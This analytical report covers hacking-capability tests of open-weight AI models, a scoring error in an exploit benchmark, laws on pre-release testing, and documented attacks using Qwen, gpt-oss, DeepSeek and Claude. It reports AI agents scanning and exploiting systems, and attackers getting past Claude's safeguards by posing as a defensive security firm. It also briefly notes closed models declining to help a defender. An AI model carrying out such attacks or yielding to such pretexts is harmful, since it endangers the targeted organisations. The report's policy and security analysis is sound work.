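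The security company Irregular has tested several open-weight models, so its results help track change from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: bounded technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 did best on the bounded tasks. It often completed the early stages of longer attacks but never finished one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was considerably more reliable over long attacks but had no verified success on the real targets.

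By late October, GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Succeeding once is a low bar, but it is relevant when attackers can keep trying.

Chinese institutes also test for these risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of recent open and closed models in seven areas, including hacking. It set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk, and no model crossed the yellow line for hacking. The analysis came out more than a year before GLM-5.3, so that result is out of date, but a developer could still set such lines before testing.

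### A score of 0.61 that should have been 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly published a badly wrong result for GLM-5.3. Based on its tests of GLM-5.2, it had reported in early October that advanced exploit-writing was still limited among open-weight models. It then ran GLM-5.3 on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, and the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

The logs showed why, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains. On 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never called the tool that runs and scores an exploit. It might have written working code and received nothing for it. The testers changed three settings that control how the scaffold handles the model's reasoning, such as whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. They then repeated the test:

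| Model | First average (of 16) | Average after changes | Tasks at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not retested | 1 |

The institute changed all three settings together, so it couldn't tell which one mattered most. Its corrected score is close to Z.ai's own, which works out at about 8.70. CAISI's figure was about 9.8, but CAISI gave the model three attempts per task and kept the best.

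The testers raised the model's score more than thirteenfold just by using it properly, without fine-tuning it or inventing a new technique. They noticed the fault because other groups had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at this kind of task, which made the low score implausible. A developer testing a new model before release has no such reports to compare with, and might welcome a score of 0.61 without suspecting a fault.

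The corrected result still doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can take over a real browser or find unknown flaws. The exploits ran in a stand-alone copy of Chrome's V8 engine, without the browser's other defences. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen analyses of them in training.

### Meta's policy after Llama 3

Meta published more about Llama 3's hacking ability than about its successor's. In February 2025 it adopted a Frontier AI Framework, which set out when it would withhold a model because of risks from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons. The framework lists outcomes to prevent, including an automated, end-to-end break-in at a company whose network follows best security practice, and the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them.

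Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" such an outcome, unless it could reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help towards the outcome without making it possible, Meta would keep the model internal until the risk fell to a moderate level. Because of the word "uniquely", the stricter limit doesn't cover a model that only matches tools already available.

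Meta released the first Llama 4 models two months later. Their model card describes tests of whether the models could automate attacks and exploit vulnerabilities, and concludes that the models don't plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. It gives no scores, tasks or comparisons for those tests, so readers can't work out how large an effect the tests might have missed, as they could for Meta's experiment in the Llama 3 paper. Meta published less of the evidence needed to check its promise, even though it had made that promise clearer.

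Meta has since moved away from releasing its best models openly. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model.

### EU law comes closest to requiring a test

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and its preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not if they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

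The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The article that sets out these duties doesn't prescribe a hacking test. The duties began to apply in August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

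The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists offensive hacking as one of four risks that signatories must assess before they put a model on the market. They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring a test with malicious fine-tuning. But the code sets no maximum score, because each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

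Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The compute threshold may miss important open-weight models. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours to train on H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so even at full speed the total would be

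2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

which is below the EU's threshold. Real training runs don't reach full speed, though lower-precision arithmetic would allow more operations per second. OpenAI's most thorough published test of an open-weight model may therefore have been one that the Act would not have presumed necessary.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and about thirteen times the estimated training compute of gpt-oss. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a covered model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe a hacking test or let the state block a release.

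The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what hacking tests measure. It covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Helping a person hack doesn't count, though the definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The uplift that Yu and colleagues measured, with people directing an open-weight agent, would fall outside the definition.

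Z.ai also falls below the revenue limit. CAISI reports that the company's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would pass $500 million in 2028. Z.ai's market value was already about $65 billion in July 2026, so revenue is a poor guide to how much testing such a company could afford.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The amended law gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Like SB 53, it requires them to explain how they assess risk but doesn't specify a hacking test.

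### Voluntary US testing and China's content rules

CAISI tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first two agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to models before and after release. In 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk. According to The Next Web, the framework did not yet cover open-weight models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering how to regulate open-weight models.

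CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test public weights, which is why it can evaluate Chinese models. To test a model before its weights are public, it needs either the developer's cooperation or a public service that runs the model. NIST mentions no agreement with Moonshot in its account of the Kimi K3 test.

China does require some tests, but they mainly concern what a model may write. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, and many of these companies must pass a security assessment. Under a technical document that supports the rules, they should check that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Developers that only publish weights, without offering a public service, fall outside the rules. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, notes that China's rules target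 political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

### Should a test be mandatory?

A law could require developers to test for hacking ability and publish the results before releasing weights, without forbidding any release. The case for such a law is that release is irreversible and voluntary testing has been inconsistent. Z.ai published nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, then published results on three benchmarks for its next model, when the results helped promote it. Under a legal duty, developers would have to publish results for every release, including when doing so was inconvenient.

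Cost is a weak objection, at least for large developers. Japan's institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks would cost $679 at commercial prices and recorded about 74 hours of running time. Staff time and good cyber ranges cost far more, but a company that can train one of these models can afford both. Testing need not delay a release for long either. Two weeks would have been enough for the tests that CAISI published on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though not for its 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2.

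Poor testing is a more serious problem. If the law required developers only to publish their results, a developer could have complied by reporting GLM-5.3's score of 0.61 in good faith. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to publish logs and having an outside group repeat part of the test. They would also need to update the required methods often, because a fixed list of benchmarks would soon become too easy, as Cybench did.

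Publishing a result prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Kimi K3's weights came out on schedule after the joint test, and few organisations can do more with four days' notice than bring forward urgent repairs. A law that also set a maximum score would have more effect but be much harder to justify, because nobody has shown which score corresponds to an unacceptable amount of harm.

A maximum score would also take tools away from defenders. In 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after closed US models declined to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each point seems right for some defenders. Hugging Face has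 engineers who can use a new model immediately, while a hospital may wait months for a software supplier.

National laws also have limited reach. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a US testing law that bound only US companies would not cover them and would put American open releases at a disadvantage. The EU can apply its rules to foreign developers that want access to its market, but if a developer blocked European downloads, other people could still copy the weights into Europe within hours.

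Any such law would need to define which models it covers. Compute thresholds are a poor fit because all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, and gpt-oss may have been below the EU's threshold. Covering every modified model would burden hobbyists who post small fine-tuned versions. Covering only dangerous models is circular, since someone has to test a model to know that it's dangerous. A workable compromise would be to give every large model and every major new version a short, cheap screening test, then fully evaluate those that score near or above the best open-weight model already available, including with malicious fine-tuning.

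## Attackers' observed use of open-weight models

Tests before release are meant to predict what attackers could do with a model, and one way to check them is against what attackers have done since. Investigators have found open-weight models used in a few real attacks. In the cases below, the models mostly did work that an ordinary program or a patient person could have done, and they ran on a company's service rather than on the attacker's own hardware.

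### Qwen inside Russian malware

In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained a program that collected information about the infected computer, copied office documents and sent them to the attackers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named the program LAMEHUG in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025).

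The LAMEHUG malware sent descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, through Hugging Face's online service. It then ran whatever commands came back instead of using prewritten ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described this as the first time the group had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Google thought the attackers had probably stolen the access tokens they used.

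The model added very little. The descriptions were fixed, so the program requested the same few things on every computer, and a short script could have done the job. An IBM X-Force advisory, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, pointed out that attackers could use a model to change tactics during a break-in without sending new malware, which might make them harder to detect. Fixed descriptions make poor use of that potential advantage. The model also gave the program more ways to fail, since the program needed a connection to Hugging Face, a working token and a correct answer.

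LAMEHUG used the same model that Wei and colleagues made better at solving high-school CTF challenges, and its task was much easier than those challenges. A refusal test probably wouldn't have predicted the misuse either, because an IT administrator might request similar commands.

CERT-UA linked the attack to the Russian group APT28 with "moderate" confidence. Google later attributed it to APT28 without that qualification. The attackers' choice of model is more certain, because the malware specified it.

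Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team said in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) that he worried about hackers downloading open models and turning down their guardrails. The developers of the LAMEHUG malware didn't need to download a model or turn down its guardrails.

### PromptLock was a university prototype

On 26 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program, which ESET called PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20b to write code that searched a computer, copied files and encrypted them. ESET had not seen it in a real attack.

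Researchers at New York University then told ESET that the PromptLock samples closely resembled their own prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that PromptLock was a research project, so it isn't a case of criminal use, though some early coverage could suggest otherwise.

The prototype is still a useful test of gpt-oss after release. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) ran it with both sizes of the model on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller. They chose open-weight models partly because commercial services block ransomware requests and suspend the accounts used to make them.

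Refusals held back the larger model more than the smaller one. When the program needed code to read sensitive files, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 7 of 30 runs, largely because it often refused, while gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 28. But a refusal didn't stop the attack. In one run the larger model declined to read the files, then wrote working code to encrypt them, so the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

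The smaller model's code followed the specified encryption method in only one of the eight runs in which it encrypted files, while the larger model's code was always correct. Most of the errors were minor, but Raz and colleagues note that some could make the files unrecoverable. Criminals who want victims to pay for recovery would do better with conventional ransomware, which uses the same tested code every time.

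The model did write different code on each run, which would make the program harder to recognise from known samples, and it could mention the victim's own files in the ransom note. But the researchers started with the program already on the victim's machine and didn't have it spread, gain administrator rights or evade security software. The results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below its "High" level for hacking.

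### DeepSeek in two campaigns

The most detailed account of a real attacker using an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

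In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for servers with a recently disclosed flaw and found one running a vulnerable version, but couldn't break in because of how its owner had configured it. The agent then compared other flaws, chose one in a more widely used product, and downloaded a published exploit. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems it had found and identified three with vulnerable versions. All three required a login that the exploit couldn't get past, so the agent failed to break in.

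An ordinary scanner could have found the vulnerable versions, but choosing a new flaw after the first one failed is harder to program in advance. The agent appears to have done that without further instructions. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That estimate looks high, since even an hour on each of the 100 sampled systems would total only 100 hours, though the agent also did some research on which product to target.

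The same hacker had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The manual attacks used different flaws against different targets, so the results aren't a clean comparison between a person and a model. The hacker had also set up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the folders used for developing exploits, so a closed model may have helped with the "manual" work. Unit 42 couldn't confirm this because no Codex chat logs had survived.

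Unit 42 calls the agent's margin of failure "narrow" because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That may be true, but the agent's task included finding such servers, and it found none. Its performance resembles test results for open-weight models from the same period, which often got through the early stages of an attack and then stalled. One session is weak support for those results, though, and Unit 42 doesn't identify the version of DeepSeek. The session took place 13 days after V4 Pro's weights were released, so the hacker could have been using V4 Pro or an older version.

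The hacker had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models but hardly used them. Unit 42 thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it had minimal safety controls. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This is some evidence that safeguards on closed models lead attackers to use open-weight ones instead. But the hacker was based in China and reached the Western tools through a proxy, so convenience or price could also explain the choice.

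A larger campaign early in 2026 had more success with simpler methods. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers got in through weak passwords on internet-facing login pages. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools.

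AWS doesn't identify those services. CyberInsider, citing the security blog Cyber and Ramen, names them as DeepSeek and Claude. If that is right, the attackers used DeepSeek in a campaign that did real damage, but they also used Claude, so it is hard to say how much DeepSeek contributed.

AWS judged that the attackers had low to medium skill and that AI let them work on a scale that would once have required a larger, more skilled team. It also found that they largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks and moved on when they met better defences. Evaluators would learn little about this kind of harm from a benchmark that measures how well a model writes exploits. Trying common passwords across thousands of devices and sorting the results takes a lot of ordinary programming but no advanced hacking skill.

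### Claude in an espionage campaign

The best-known case of an AI model carrying out attacks involved a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company detected in mid-September that year. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on its own.

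Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, describes the group a little more tentatively as a "likely China nexus" actor.

Claude did much more here than the Qwen model did in LAMEHUG. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Claude found internal systems, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move through a victim's network, adapting when it met something unexpected. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final download of stolen data. An ordinary program can automate each of Claude's steps, but it can't easily decide what to try next in an unfamiliar network.

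The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. So keeping the weights private didn't prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic detect the activity, ban the accounts and adjust its safeguards.

A state-backed group with a custom scaffold and an individual using mostly public tools would probably get different results even from the same model, so the failure of the DeepSeek attacks eight months after this campaign doesn't show that open-weight models were at least eight months behind.

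### Why the public record favours closed models

Investigators learned which model was involved in a different way in each case:

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | How investigators found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder (open) | Hugging Face's service | The malware specified the model |
| PromptLock prototype | gpt-oss-20b (open) | Researchers' own set-up | Samples on VirusTotal |
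| Espionage campaign | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| FortiGate break-ins | DeepSeek (open) and Claude (closed), according to CyberInsider | Commercial services | The attackers left files on a public server |
| Unit 42's case | DeepSeek (open) | DeepSeek's service | The agent exposed the hacker's files by mistake |

A company that runs a model for its customers can look for misuse in their requests. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity over one year, including only accounts with enough detail to study. When an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, no company sees the requests. Investigators usually learn that the attacker used a model only if the attacker makes a mistake or leaves the model's name in the malware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says skilled attackers may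 choose open models to avoid monitoring.

Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 break-ins, 800 with open-weight models on their own machines and 200 with closed models. If providers detect half of the closed-model cases and investigators identify the model in 1% of the open-weight cases, the public will hear about 100 cases with closed models and eight with open-weight ones. Closed models would make up 93% of the known cases but 20% of all cases. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the published counts can't be corrected for this bias.

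Even when investigators can tell that AI was involved, they may not be able to identify the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped them, because the exploit code had features typical of AI writing, such as long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It didn't believe the model was Gemini but couldn't identify it.

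Criminals' own claims are weak evidence of which models they use. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes Xantharox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as custom-built AI for hacking but that ran on public models, including Gemini.

The bias also affects trends. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase.

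Providers miss some misuse of closed models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals used a victim's stolen key to run Claude for about three weeks. The case supports Commey's assumption that determined attackers can find ways to use closed models.

### Checking the tests against real attacks

A documented case can show that attackers have used a model for a particular task. In the LAMEHUG case, the task was generating simple commands, and in Unit 42's case it was choosing flaws and targets. If the same model failed at that task in a test, the failure would need an explanation, such as weak elicitation in the test or an easier target in the real attack.

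The lack of a documented case is much weaker evidence. If investigators identified the model in 1% of attacks, 100 attacks with a particular model would still have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of producing no public case. None of these investigations identified Llama 3 405B, gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K3.1 Pro as the model in a real attack, so they can't confirm or refute the developers' tests of those models.

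Investigations also take time, and Unit 42 published its findings 12 weeks after the session it recovered. Models improved in the meantime. In August 2026, Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW said that six months earlier an open-source model would have got lost on a long, complex task (Johnson, 2026, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). In XBOW's newer tests, cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, were useful for such work. Attacks from early 2026 may therefore reveal little about what attackers can do with current models, especially as repeated attempts get cheaper.

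The cases also do not measure how much harm a model added. To measure this, investigators would need to know what the same attackers would have achieved without the model. In its 2026 account, Anthropic tries to judge uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth, but without a comparison group like the one in Yu and colleagues' trial.

Even a good estimate of the harm a model added wouldn't show how much its open release added. The hacker in Unit 42's report used DeepSeek's own service, which could have existed even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. LAMEHUG depended more on open release, because Hugging Face could offer the Qwen model only after Alibaba had published it. Investigators didn't find the attackers running downloaded weights on their own machines in either case. Companies that host open-weight models could make the record less one-sided by publishing how many accounts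 they ban for hacking and which models those accounts used, but the record would still omit private use.
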